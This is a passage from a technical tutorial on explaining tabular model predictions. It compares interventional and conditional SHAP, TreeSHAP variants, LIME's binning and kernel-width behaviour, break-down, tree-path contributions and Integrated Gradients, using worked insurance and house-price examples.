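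The *interventional* mode compares the instance with one background row at a time. A split matters only when the two would take different branches, in which case the branch depends on whether the feature is present. Each leaf's contribution then depends on only two counts of the features along its path, so the work per node is constant. With R background rows, the running time grows as T × R × L. The SHAP package's tree explainer uses this mode when the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise.

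The choice can change the contributions considerably. Suppose the insurer's 100 training rows consist of 20 smokers, 8 of them obese, and 80 non-smokers, 12 of them obese. A tree can represent the cost formula by splitting first on smoking or first on obesity, and its predictions are the same either way. With these rows as the reference, the base value is 5,800 and the contributions for an obese smoker sum to 20,200.

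| Calculation | Smoking | Obesity |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on smoking first | +14,800 | +5,400 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on obesity first | +11,000 | +9,200 |
| Interventional | +13,300 | +6,900 |
| Exact conditional | +12,500 | +7,700 |

The path-dependent mode approximates conditional values. Chen, Covert and colleagues classify it as biased but free of random error. Here its errors go in opposite directions depending on the order of the splits, which a reader of the explanation has no reason to care about. The interventional result is the same for both trees. With a suitable set of background rows, the interventional mode is therefore preferable to the path-dependent mode, which is the default when no background rows are supplied.

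### Faster algorithms

In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) say that the path-dependent mode is nevertheless the most widely used because it is fast. They make it faster by writing the Shapley value in another way. Suppose every other feature is present with probability p. In the insurance formula with the healthy reference, adding smoking then raises the expected output by 8,000 + 15,000p. The average over all p from 0 to 1 is 15,500, which is the Shapley contribution. For a tree, the change in expected output is always a polynomial in p, and evaluating it at eight fixed values of p gives the average to the limit of ordinary computer precision.

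The new algorithm ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors across 12 benchmark models. XGBoost's developers have merged it for the release after version 3.2.0. The SHAP package calls XGBoost's code for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models. Because the algorithm computes the same quantity as TreeSHAP, its results still depend on the order of splits.

Linear TreeSHAP, an earlier variant, ran about 4 to 20 times as fast as TreeSHAP in the *QuadraSHAP* (2026) benchmarks on large text-classification ensembles. But Wettenstein and colleagues point out that it is numerically unstable, which can make its attributions less accurate. Checking completeness helps reveal rounding errors, because these algorithms don't force the total to match the prediction.

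Fast tree algorithms can also help explain other models. The method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits a tree model to approximate the original, then computes exact values from the trees. Any remaining error comes from differences between the two models.

### Absent features: a worked example

The interventional and conditional treatments of absent features amount to two rules for v(S). With x_S for the instance's values of the features in S, and X for a random row of the data, they are

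interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, values of the other features in X)

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over rows in which the features in S equal x_S

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, then assumed independent features to make it computable, which turns it into the interventional rule. Most software still uses the interventional rule, but the R package shapr estimates conditional values (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa 2025, *midr*).

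A model that ignores one of its features shows how much the rules can differ. Let f = x₁, and let x₁ and x₂ be Gaussian features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The instance has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.5, so the prediction is 0.5 and the base value is 0. For standardised Gaussian features, the expected value of x₁ given x₂ is the correlation times x₂, here 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

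| Present features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the conditional contributions:

x₁: ½ × [(0.5 − 0) + (0.5 − 1.2)] = −0.1

x₂: ½ × [(1.2 − 0) + (0.5 − 0.5)] = +0.6

The interventional contributions are 0.5 and 0. Both pairs sum to 0.5, but under the conditional rule x₂, which the model doesn't use, gets more than the whole deviation, and x₁, the only feature in the formula, gets a negative contribution. This happens because the expected x₁ given x₂ = 1.5 is 1.2, and the actual value is lower. Such a row is somewhat unusual, since only about one in thirty rows with x₁ = 0.5 has an x₂ this high.

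Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general result for a linear model with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and two standardised features with correlation ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, these give −0.1 and +0.6 again. Janzing and colleagues explain that the dummy axiom still holds because it concerns v. Under the conditional rule, learning x₂ changes v even though f does not depend on x₂.

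### The case for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional rule is correct in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number entered into the program. Only the entered numbers cause the output, so to find the effect of one, you set that number and leave the others distributed as they were, as the interventional rule does. The argument doesn't require knowing how the real features influence each other. It also implies that better estimates of conditional values would not improve SHAP.

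Rozenfeld adds that, for two features, the conditional contributions average the results of assuming each causal direction. In the example, the contributions would be 0.5 and 0 if x₁ caused x₂, and −0.7 and 1.2 if x₂ caused x₁. The conditional rule uses no evidence about which direction is correct.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested the two rules on loan data. They trained a linear logistic regression model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their contributions, and reset as many as ten of the top-ranked features to their means. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because an interventional contribution equals the change in the raw score from resetting that feature to its mean. The experiment still illustrates that a rejected applicant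 gains nothing by changing a feature the model ignores.

The main objection to the interventional rule is that it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld notes that if the features include age and driving licence, the rule can combine a child's age with an adult's licence. The training data contains no such cases, so a tree ensemble's or neural network's outputs for them are arbitrary, yet they enter the average. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

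For linear models, that warning is convincing only if one already accepts the conditional values as correct. The house formula gives a sensible difference between any two areas, and the contribution of +40,000 describes that difference accurately. The problem is real for flexible models, but Rozenfeld attributes it to sparse data and poor extrapolation, which analysts can partly remedy, and argues that the conditional rule is wrong in principle. Chen, Covert and colleagues also consider unrealistic inputs useful because such inputs can reveal which of two correlated features the model uses.

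### The case for conditional values

Conditional values instead show how informative each feature is about the prediction, given how features vary together in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues call them "true to the data" and interventional values "true to the model". To illustrate a search for genes that affect a drug's success, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that keeps few features. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because the Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and conditional values give the others some of the credit. This helps a researcher who wants to see the whole group when looking for candidates to test.

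Conditional values can also reveal features that act as proxies for an omitted one. The same researchers predicted mortality from four features, including waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). The conditional rule still gave BMI substantial credit because BMI correlates with the features in the model. If the omitted feature were a protected characteristic, this credit could alert an auditor that the model depends on it indirectly. Chen, Janizek and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis can find such proxies too.

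The BMI result is also the standard objection, because someone who reads that BMI affected a prediction will assume that the model used it. Adding BMI to the list of explained features also lowered the credit of the other four, although the model had not changed. Defenders reply that crediting an unused feature is correct when the goal is to measure information. That is sound, but the reader has to know what the numbers measure. Chen, Janizek and colleagues themselves think that being true to the model is the best choice for most explanations of predictions.

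Estimation is also difficult. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in the data will have exactly that height, so there are almost no rows to average. One solution is to train a regression that predicts the model's output from the features in S alone, but this takes a separate regression for nearly every subset.

Tabular foundation models make that approach more practical. TabPFN, the best-known example, is a neural network that its developers trained on over 100 million synthetic tables. Given a table of known rows, it predicts new ones without further training. Olsen and Christensen used it to estimate v(S) for arbitrary models and measured the average squared difference between the estimates and the full prediction, where lower is better. Shellfish data with eight features, some of them highly correlated, gave these results:

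| Method | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 9.144 | about 4 minutes |
| Best earlier method | 1.180 | about 12 hours |
| TabPFN, best version | 1.142 | about 4 minutes |

The time comparison favors TabPFN, which ran on a GPU while the other methods ran on a CPU. TabPFN also did worse on models whose output changes in steps. For a random forest trained on wine data, its best score was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for estimates from random forests (lower is better). That is nearly twice as high, although Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN's results on such models as slightly worse. This weakness matters because most tabular regression models are tree ensembles.

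Other researchers build the explanation into the foundation model. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes ShapPFN, whose training includes a penalty for inaccurate Shapley values. In the paper's tests, which covered only classification, ShapPFN's predictions were about as accurate as a random forest's and less accurate than TabPFN's.

### Near-duplicate features

Near-duplicate columns are the extreme case of correlation. Janzing and colleagues consider the model f = x₁, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above its mean. The interventional rule attributes all of this difference to x₁, while the conditional rule attributes ¼ to each column.

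In practice, the model may use both copies. Suppose the house table has a second, almost identical measurement of floor area, and area is unrelated to age. A regression could learn any pair of coefficients for the two area columns that sums to 2,000 and make practically the same predictions. For the house that is 20 m² larger than average, the two columns would contribute as follows.

| Coefficients | Interventional | Conditional |
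|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 0 | +40,000 and 0 | +20,000 and +20,000 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | +20,000 and +20,000 | +20,000 and +20,000 |
| 5,000 and −3,000 | +100,000 and −60,000 | +20,000 and +20,000 |

Interventional values accurately reflect what the model does, but how it treats near-duplicate features can be an accident of training. A Lasso tends towards the first row. An Elastic Net, which also penalises the squares of the coefficients, tends towards the second. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that switching to an Elastic Net made interventional values spread credit among correlated genes too. An unpenalised regression can produce the third row.

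Conditional values are stable across the three models, but a feature's value shrinks as more copies of it are added. With five copies of area, each copy would get +8,000, and age, at −10,000, would look like the most important feature of the house.

Adding up the duplicates' contributions avoids both problems, since the total for area is +40,000 in every case. Aas and colleagues propose summing contributions this way within groups of dependent features. The two rules can still give different group totals if features in the group correlate with features outside it.

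## Fitting a local linear model (LIME)

Like KernelSHAP, LIME fits a weighted linear model to on/off versions of the features, but it gives more weight to altered rows that resemble the instance. A feature that is "on" has the instance's exact value in KernelSHAP, whereas in LIME's default version for tables it only has to fall in the same range as the instance's value.

### The default algorithm

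Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse this default version mathematically. For a regression model with d numerical features, it works as follows:

1. Divide each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the rows.
2. Generate 5,000 altered rows. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random and draw a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
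3. Record the model's prediction for each row.
4. Replace each value with an indicator, which is 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the instance's value and 0 otherwise.
5. Give each row the weight exp(−m / 2w²), where m is the number of features on which the row falls outside the instance's bin, and w is the *kernel width*.
6. Fit a linear model from the indicators to the predictions by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.
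7. Display the largest coefficients, each labelled with its bin, such as "100 < area ≤ 125".

By default, an explanation contains at most ten features, according to the *lime package* page of the LIME documentation. If the data has more columns, the package selects ten and fits the final model to those. Because step 2 draws the features independently, the selection hardly affects the remaining coefficients, but it does change the surrogate's intercept. Drawing the features independently also means that the altered rows can combine values that never occur together, as they can under the interventional treatment.

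Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as √(0.75d), but the source code in *lime tabular* sets it to 0.75√d. For ten features, the first formula gives 2.74 and the second gives 2.37. Both kernels are wide. With the code's default, for any number of features, a row that falls outside the instance's bin on every feature still gets 41% of the weight of a row that matches on all of them.

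For regression, LIME's source code stores the coefficients twice, under label 1 as fitted and under label 0 with every sign reversed. The function `as_map` returns both sets, so someone reading the label 0 set could misread every sign.

### What a coefficient means

Suppose the quartile bins of the house data have these averages:

| | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
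|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (m²) | 65 | 85 | 115 | 135 |
| Age (years) | 4 | 12 | 28 | 36 |

The example house, with 120 m² and 30 years, falls in the third quarter on both features. If the kernel is so wide that all rows have practically equal weight, the coefficient of a feature is the average prediction for rows inside the instance's bin minus the average for rows outside it. With p bins, the instance's bin holds a share 1/p of the rows, so this difference equals

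coefficient = p/(p − 1) × (average prediction in the bin − overall average)

A least-squares fit with a constant term also reproduces the overall average. Each indicator is 1 in a share 1/p of the rows, which gives

surrogate intercept = overall average − (sum of coefficients)/p

The average area in the house's bin is 15 m² above the overall average, so the average prediction there is 30,000 above the overall average of 380,000, and area's attribution is 4/3 × 30,000 = +40,000. The average age in its bin is 8 years above the overall average, which lowers the average prediction by 8,000, so age's attribution is 4/3 × −8,000 = −10,667. The surrogate's intercept is 380,000 − 29,333/4 = 372,667, and its prediction for the house is 372,667 + 29,333 = 402,000. Completeness fails because the model predicts 410,000, which is 8,000 more than the sum of the intercept and the attributions.

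The 8,000 is missing because the surrogate's inputs show only that the house is in the third quarter on both features. The surrogate therefore returns the model's average prediction for such houses, which average 115 m² and 28 years. Its intercept is the average prediction for houses outside both bins, so it differs from both the base value and the model intercept.

The +40,000 for area equals the Shapley contribution only by coincidence. The coefficient means that houses in this size range get predictions 40,000 higher, on average, than houses outside it. It isn't a slope, and it doesn't depend on where in the bin the house lies. If the bin runs from 100 to 125 m², houses of 105 and 124 m² get the same coefficient, although their predictions differ by 38,000. At 126 m² the coefficient jumps to +93,333, and at 99 m² it becomes −40,000.

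### The general formulas

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that as the number of altered rows grows, the coefficients settle at fixed values for any kernel width. The theorem assumes that the model's predictions are bounded, that the instance lies within the range of the bins, and that the regression has no ridge penalty. Write A for the weighted average prediction over all altered rows, and Aⱼ for the weighted average over those in the instance's bin on feature j. Their formulas can then take the same form as the wide-kernel ones:

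c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) × exp(−1/2w²)

coefficient of feature j = pc/(pc − 1) × (Aⱼ − A)

surrogate intercept = A − (sum of coefficients)/(pc)

As the width grows, c approaches 1 and the weighted averages approach ordinary averages. The proof guarantees accuracy only for samples far larger than 5,000 rows, but in experiments with 5,000 rows and 10 or 20 features, the coefficients matched the formulas closely.

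For a linear model, the kernel width cancels out, so the house's coefficients and intercept would be the same for any width. Each LIME coefficient is the model's own coefficient times the difference between the feature's average in the instance's bin and its average over the other bins. This difference can be zero even for a feature that matters. For example, if the data are evenly spread and the number of bins is odd, the feature's average in the middle bin equals its average over the other bins. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained one prediction of a ten-feature linear model, switching from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

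A feature that the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But a feature that the model uses only for other kinds of rows can get a large one. This matters for tree models, which add amounts that apply only when several features fall in certain ranges. Suppose a tree predicts 300,000 for most houses, 400,000 for those in both the largest and the oldest quarter, and 290,000 for those in both the largest and the newest quarter. A large new house would gain 10,000 if it were smaller. Without the ridge penalty, LIME would give the following coefficients for its area:

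| Kernel width | Coefficient of "largest quarter" |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −10,000 |
| 0.47 | 0 |
| 1.06 (default for two features) | +18,500 |
| Very large | +22,500 |

LIME compares the house with smaller new houses when the kernel is narrow, but averages over houses of all ages when it is wide. Including the oldest houses, for which size adds 100,000, can change the sign of the attribution to size. Garreau and von Luxburg found such a change of sign in a model trained on wine data and call it worrying.

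In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider it a basic flaw of both LIME and Shapley values that they credit features the model does not use locally. In their example, a model switches between two linear formulas depending on the sign of one feature, and both methods credit features from the formula that does not apply to the instance. In the house example, the interventional Shapley contribution of area is also positive, about +4,700. The objection is decisive for a reader who wants to know how the model behaves near this house, but weaker for one who asks how the house differs from houses in general, because that comparison includes the oldest houses.

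### The variant without bins

Setting `discretize_continuous=False` turns off the bins. The package then draws each feature from a normal distribution with the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and fits the surrogate to standardised features. Each coefficient is the change in the surrogate's prediction when the feature increases by one standard deviation. If areas have a standard deviation of 30 m², the coefficient of area in the house model is 2,000 × 30 = 60,000 for every house, and the analyst divides by 30 to get the slope per square metre.

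Multiplying such a coefficient by the instance's standardised value gives the feature's contribution. The house is 20 m² larger than average, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, so floor area contributes 2/3 × 60,000 = +40,000. Age likewise contributes −10,000. For a linear model, these contributions and the surrogate intercept of 380,000 add up to the prediction, apart from a tiny effect of the ridge penalty.

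Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, advises against bins and suggests showing each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. With unstandardised values, area would again get 240,000, measured from a floor area of zero. Standardising the values avoids this because zero then means the average.

By default, the package draws the altered rows around the average of the training data, even when the instance is far from it. The option `sample_around_instance` centres them on the instance instead, which makes more sense for a local explanation.

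### Choosing the kernel width

Kopper shows how much the width matters when the model is curved. In one experiment, a random forest learned a wave-shaped relationship between a feature and the outcome. The curve's slope at the chosen point is about −4.5. LIME recovered this slope with a width of 0.08, but with a width of 2 the average slope was +0.64 because the surrogate followed the overall trend.

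In another simulation, a feature had a true slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect beyond it. Widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7 gave good estimates on both sides of the threshold. Smaller widths gave erratic coefficients, and larger widths gave coefficients closer to the average slope of about 2.5. Kopper therefore recommends the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable.

That rule is hard to apply to real data. Kopper explained a random forest's predictions of daily bicycle rentals at widths from almost 0 to 20, keeping the three most influential features each time. For one day, temperature, wind speed and weather stood out at widths between 0.5 and 1. Many other days had no such range, and their explanations went straight from erratic to global as the width grew.

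Amoukou and Brunel applied LIME to a random forest trained on German credit data. When they halved the kernel width from the median distance between rows, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. The model was a classifier, but LIME fits its linear model to the classifier's numeric score, so signs can also change when a model predicts a price.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large kernel widths and consider the default satisfactory. Molnar, in the online chapter *LIME*, considers the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem and recommends using the method only with great care. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that the default width is too large to count as local. A wide kernel gives stable coefficients, but they describe the model's average behaviour. An analyst who wants local behaviour needs a narrower kernel and then has to check that enough altered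 rows still have non-negligible weight.

With ten features and four bins, only about one altered row in a million matches the instance on every feature. At the default width, the weights of 5,000 rows add up to about 2,600, but at a width of 0.5 the expected total is about 0.14, not counting the copy of the instance that the package includes. At the smaller width, the ridge penalty, which has a strength of 1, pulls the coefficients towards zero. *GLIME* (2023) identifies this imbalance between the weights and the penalty as a cause of LIME's instability. It proposes drawing rows close to the instance instead of drawing them widely and giving most of them almost no weight. One version of GLIME approaches the same coefficients as LIME with far fewer rows.

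### Instability between runs

LIME's coefficients depend on random rows, so they change from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed. With 5,000 equally weighted rows and the bins above, the coefficient of age in the house model has a standard error of about 1,900. Most runs would give a coefficient between −14,000 and −7,000, even though the model is a simple formula. Using 20,000 rows would halve the standard error. Fixing the seed makes the result reproducible but does not reduce the error, so a better check is to repeat the explanation with different seeds and report the spread of each coefficient.

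Researchers often reduce the spread between LIME runs to a single score, which can hide differences in the size and sign of the coefficients. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses the average cosine similarity between the coefficient vectors of different runs. This score ignores size: if one run's coefficients were all half as large as another's, it would still be 1. It can also stay high when a smaller coefficient changes sign. If age went from −10,667 to +10,667 while area stayed at +40,000, the similarity would still be 0.87.

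An application to energy systems, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), instead repeats each explanation ten times and measures how far the coefficients lie from their average, relative to the size of that average. This measure captures changes in size, but it too gives one number for all features. *ABLE* (2025) also treats an explanation as unstable if it changes a great deal after a small change to the instance. Default LIME does badly on this test when the instance is near the edge of a bin.

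### The local fit score

Along with the coefficients, the package returns the surrogate intercept, the surrogate's prediction for the instance and a fit score, R². The score measures how much of the variation in the model's predictions over the altered rows the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between model and surrogate) / (sum of squared differences between model and its average)

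LIME weights each squared difference between the linear model's prediction and the original model's prediction by how close the row is to the instance. A fit score of 1 means a perfect fit. In the energy application, a high score is taken as evidence that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well.

With bins, the score can be low even when the model is linear. An indicator for the third quarter has the same value for houses in the lowest and highest quarters, so the surrogate misses most of the variation in price. For the linear house formula, the score is at most about 0.10 when all rows have equal weight. Without bins, it would be almost exactly 1.

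A high R² can also be misleading. Kopper points out that with a very narrow kernel, many different surrogates fit extremely well because "local" then refers to little more than the instance itself. Comparing scores across widths therefore doesn't show which width to choose. Comparing the surrogate's prediction for the instance with the model's, here 402,000 and 410,000, also helps because R² gives little information about the fit at this one point.

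### Repairs and comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many modified versions of LIME and sorts LIME's problems into five kinds: poor locality, poor fit, explanations that are hard to understand, instability and slow computation. Fixing one problem can worsen another. Most of the fixes relevant to tables change either how LIME draws the altered rows or what kind of surrogate it fits.

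Shrestha and colleagues' HF-LIME changes both how LIME samples rows and what surrogate it fits. It draws rows from a ball around the instance and fits a piecewise-linear surrogate, whose slope can change where the model's does. In tests on five datasets with three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths, its average error in reproducing the model's scores was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but keeps a linear surrogate, reduced the error by 47%, so most of the gain seems to come from the sampling. The test rows also came from that ball, which favours methods that fit their surrogates to rows drawn from it.

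A closer fit does not by itself make the contributions better. HF-LIME's surrogate consists of terms that are zero on one side of a threshold and rise linearly with distance from it on the other, and the method combines the coefficients of all terms for the same feature. If it adds them, a feature with a nonzero linear effect can get a contribution of zero. For example, a line with slope 2 can consist of one term with coefficient 2 to the right of the threshold and another with coefficient −2 to the left, and these coefficients add up to zero.

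Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the altered rows, convert it into a small neural network with gradual instead of abrupt splits, and adjust it to match the model more closely. They report that it consistently fits better than the usual surrogates but takes more computation. Such a surrogate does not have one coefficient per feature, so a reader who needs an additive explanation must derive the contributions from it.

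Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, which does not use a local surrogate. It groups rows for which leaving out each feature reduces predictive accuracy by similar amounts, then gives each row its group's average reduction for each feature. In the two-formula example, this avoids crediting features from the wrong formula, provided the groups match the regions where each formula applies. But because the scores measure lost accuracy, they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction, and they do not add up to the deviation.

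Comparisons that include LIME can also use very different settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ran it with 200 altered rows and a kernel width of 0.1, while the Python package defaults to 5,000 rows and, for ten features, a width of 2.37. With a kernel as narrow as 0.1, hardly any of the 200 rows would carry weight unless the alterations were also very small. The R package's manual on tidymodels lists Gower distance, a measure for mixed numerical and categorical data, as the default. When Kopper examined the package in 2019, this option bypassed the kernel and produced global explanations. A result about LIME therefore applies only to the settings used, and agreement or disagreement with SHAP may reflect those settings as much as the methods.

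## Sequential, tree-path and gradient methods

Shapley values can take many model evaluations, and LIME depends on random rows. Several cheaper methods instead follow a single route from the reference to the instance and record how the prediction changes on the way. The insurance formula shows how much the route matters:

cost = 3,000 + 8,000 × smoker + 15,000 × smoker × obese

It predicts 26,000 for an obese smoker and 3,000 for a non-obese non-smoker.

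### Break-down

Staniak and Biecek (2018) introduced break-down in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*. The method starts from the average prediction over the background data. It sets the first feature to the instance's value in every row, records the change in the average prediction, then keeps that feature fixed and does the same for the next. After the last feature, every row equals the instance, so the changes add up exactly to the difference between the instance's prediction and the starting average.

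With the healthy person as the reference, break-down gives one of the two results worked out earlier. If smoking comes first, it gets 8,000 and obesity gets 15,000; if obesity comes first, it gets 0 and smoking gets 23,000. Whichever feature comes second gets the whole interaction, so in a model without interactions the order makes no difference. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, prove that averaging break-down over all orders gives the Shapley values.

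Staniak and Biecek choose the order with a greedy search. The "step-up" version starts with no feature fixed and at each step fixes the one that moves the average prediction farthest from the base value. The "step-down" version starts from the instance and at each step releases the feature that changes the prediction least. For the obese smoker, both versions put smoking first. With ten features, the step-up search needs 55 averages, compared with 1,024 for exact Shapley values.

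Staniak and Biecek argue that an explanation using a single order is easier to interpret than an average over orders. But the search can choose different orders for different customers. The smoking contribution may then include an interaction for one customer but not for another, so the two amounts are not comparable. Using one fixed order for all customers avoids this, but whoever chooses the order has to justify it.

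The order of the variables can also change an attribution's sign. Gosiewska and Biecek explained a random forest's prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class on the Titanic had a 96.4% chance of surviving. They fixed his sex first. When ticket class came next, second class lowered the average prediction by 6.6 percentage points, and age then raised it by 81.2 points. When age came before class, age raised the prediction by 26.6 points and second class raised it by another 48. In this model, second class slightly lowers the average passenger's chances but greatly raises a small child's.

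One proposal is to draw random feature orders and plot the range of each feature's contribution. For smoking in the insurance formula, the range would be 8,000 to 23,000. This range has been called uncertainty, but sampling more orders will not shrink it, because it comes from the interaction in the formula.

iBreakDown lets two features enter the explanation as a single item when their interaction is large. In the insurance formula, the interaction of 15,000 exceeds smoking's separate effect of 8,000, so the explanation would have one entry of +23,000 for smoking and obesity together. This avoids splitting the interaction between the two features, but the reader no longer learns that smoking alone adds 8,000.

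Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 5,600 predictions from 28 classification datasets. They report interactions in about 71% of the explanations, although the counts in their tables come to about 36%. The share was about half for random forests and about 15% for boosted trees with one split each, which are additive models. The output scale is a likelier cause than the correlated features that Gosiewska and Biecek suggest. Boosted classifiers add up log-odds, and converting the total into a probability makes the effects interact, as does converting log prices into currency. Fixing a feature in every row regardless of the others cannot create an interaction in an additive model, even when the features are correlated.

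### Tree-path contributions

Each node of a regression tree has an average outcome for the training rows that reached it. The tree-path method follows the instance from the root to its leaf and attributes each change in this average to the feature used for that split. The root average is the base value. The analyst averages each feature's contributions over the trees in a random forest and adds them up in a boosted ensemble.

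According to *tree explainer*, a software project that computes such contributions, Kuz'min and colleagues introduced the idea for regression in 2011, and Palczewska and colleagues extended it to classification in 2013. Ando Saabas developed the same idea independently and described it in a 2014 blog post, *Why model interpretation?* Many papers therefore call the results Saabas values. His Python package, treeinterpreter, computes them for scikit-learn models.

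Suppose the insurer's training data contain the four combinations of smoking and obesity equally often. The average cost is then 10,750 overall, 18,500 for smokers and 14,500 for obese people. A tree can split on either feature first.

| Method | Smoking | Obesity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree path, smoking split first | +7,750 | +7,500 |
| Tree path, obesity split first | +11,500 | +3,750 |
| Shapley values, same data | +9,625 | +5,625 |

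Both trees have the same four leaves and differ only in the node between the root and the leaf, which holds the smokers' average in one tree and the obese people's average in the other. The model never outputs either average, but the tree-path method uses them to build the explanation. The method is effectively break-down in the order of the tree's splits.

A method has *implementation invariance* if models that compute the same function always get the same explanation. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) note in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that neither Saabas's method nor path-dependent TreeSHAP has this property. The problem is worse for Saabas's method. When features are independent, as in this example, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the Shapley values in the table for both trees, but Saabas's tree-path contributions still differ between the trees.

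When features are correlated, even the sign of an attribution can depend on the tree. Suppose 50 of 100 people smoke, and 10 of the smokers and 40 of the non-smokers are obese. Obese people then cost less than average, because few of them smoke. An obese smoker gets −900 for obesity if the tree splits on obesity first and +12,000 if it splits on smoking first, although obesity never lowers a prediction in this model. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP can also give the same feature opposite signs for two equivalent trees.

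The tree-path method also violates consistency, meaning that a feature's contribution can fall when the model relies on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small trees that score disease risk from fever and cough. All four combinations of the symptoms are equally common. The first tree gives 80 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise, and it splits on fever first. A patient with both symptoms gets +20 for fever and +40 for cough. The second tree adds 10 whenever there is a cough, and it splits on cough first because cough now matters more. The same patient's contribution for cough falls to +25, although its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

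The method gives splits near the root too little credit when a prediction requires several conditions at once. For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 if five equally important binary features are all 1, and 0 otherwise, with all combinations equally common. When all five are 1, the first split gets 1/32 of credit and the last gets 1/2. Few people seem to find this natural. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 online workers to divide the 60-point rise in the first fever-and-cough tree. Equal credit was the most popular answer, and giving more credit to the later split was the least popular of the three patterns they describe.

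Averaging over many trees helps if the trees split in different orders. If half the trees in a forest split on smoking first and half on obesity first, the average is exactly the Shapley result in the table. Lundberg and colleagues noted that the two methods converge for an infinite ensemble of random, fully grown trees on binary features. Real tree learners tend to split on the strongest feature first, so the orders do not balance. Interventional TreeSHAP is exact for a given set of background rows, so there is little reason other than speed to choose tree-path contributions for new work.

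### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks have no nodes to follow, but they do have slopes. Integrated Gradients moves all features from the reference to the instance together, in a straight line, and adds up each feature's effect along the way. For an instance x and a reference x′, the contribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The derivative is the model's slope with respect to feature i, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the instance. The integral is therefore the feature's average slope along the line. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017, but Sarpong and Commey point out that its formula is the same as that of the Aumann–Shapley value, an older rule for sharing costs.

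In the insurance formula, the slope for smoking is 8,000 + 15,000 × obese and the slope for obesity is 15,000 × smoker. On the line from the healthy person to the obese smoker, both features equal α. The contributions are

smoking: ∫₀¹ (8,000 + 15,000α) dα = 8,000 + 7,500 = 15,500

obesity: ∫₀¹ 15,000α dα = 7,500

These add up to the deviation of 23,000. Completeness holds for any differentiable model because the slopes times the distances moved give the rate at which the prediction changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Any other smooth path between the same two points gives the same total but may divide it differently among the features.

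Software typically approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. With 20 steps and the slope taken at the end of each, the contributions above would be 15,875 and 7,875, which is 750 too much in total. A completeness check can therefore reveal that there are too few steps. The method does not work for tree models, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps.

### When Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ

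Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values of 15,500 and 7,500 because both methods divide a product of several features' distances from the reference equally among those features. For the same single reference, they therefore agree on any formula in which each feature enters every term at most to the first power. They also agree on any sum of smooth functions that each involve one feature. The agreement holds when both methods are averaged over the same background rows. With the four equally common groups, both methods give 9,625 and 5,625.

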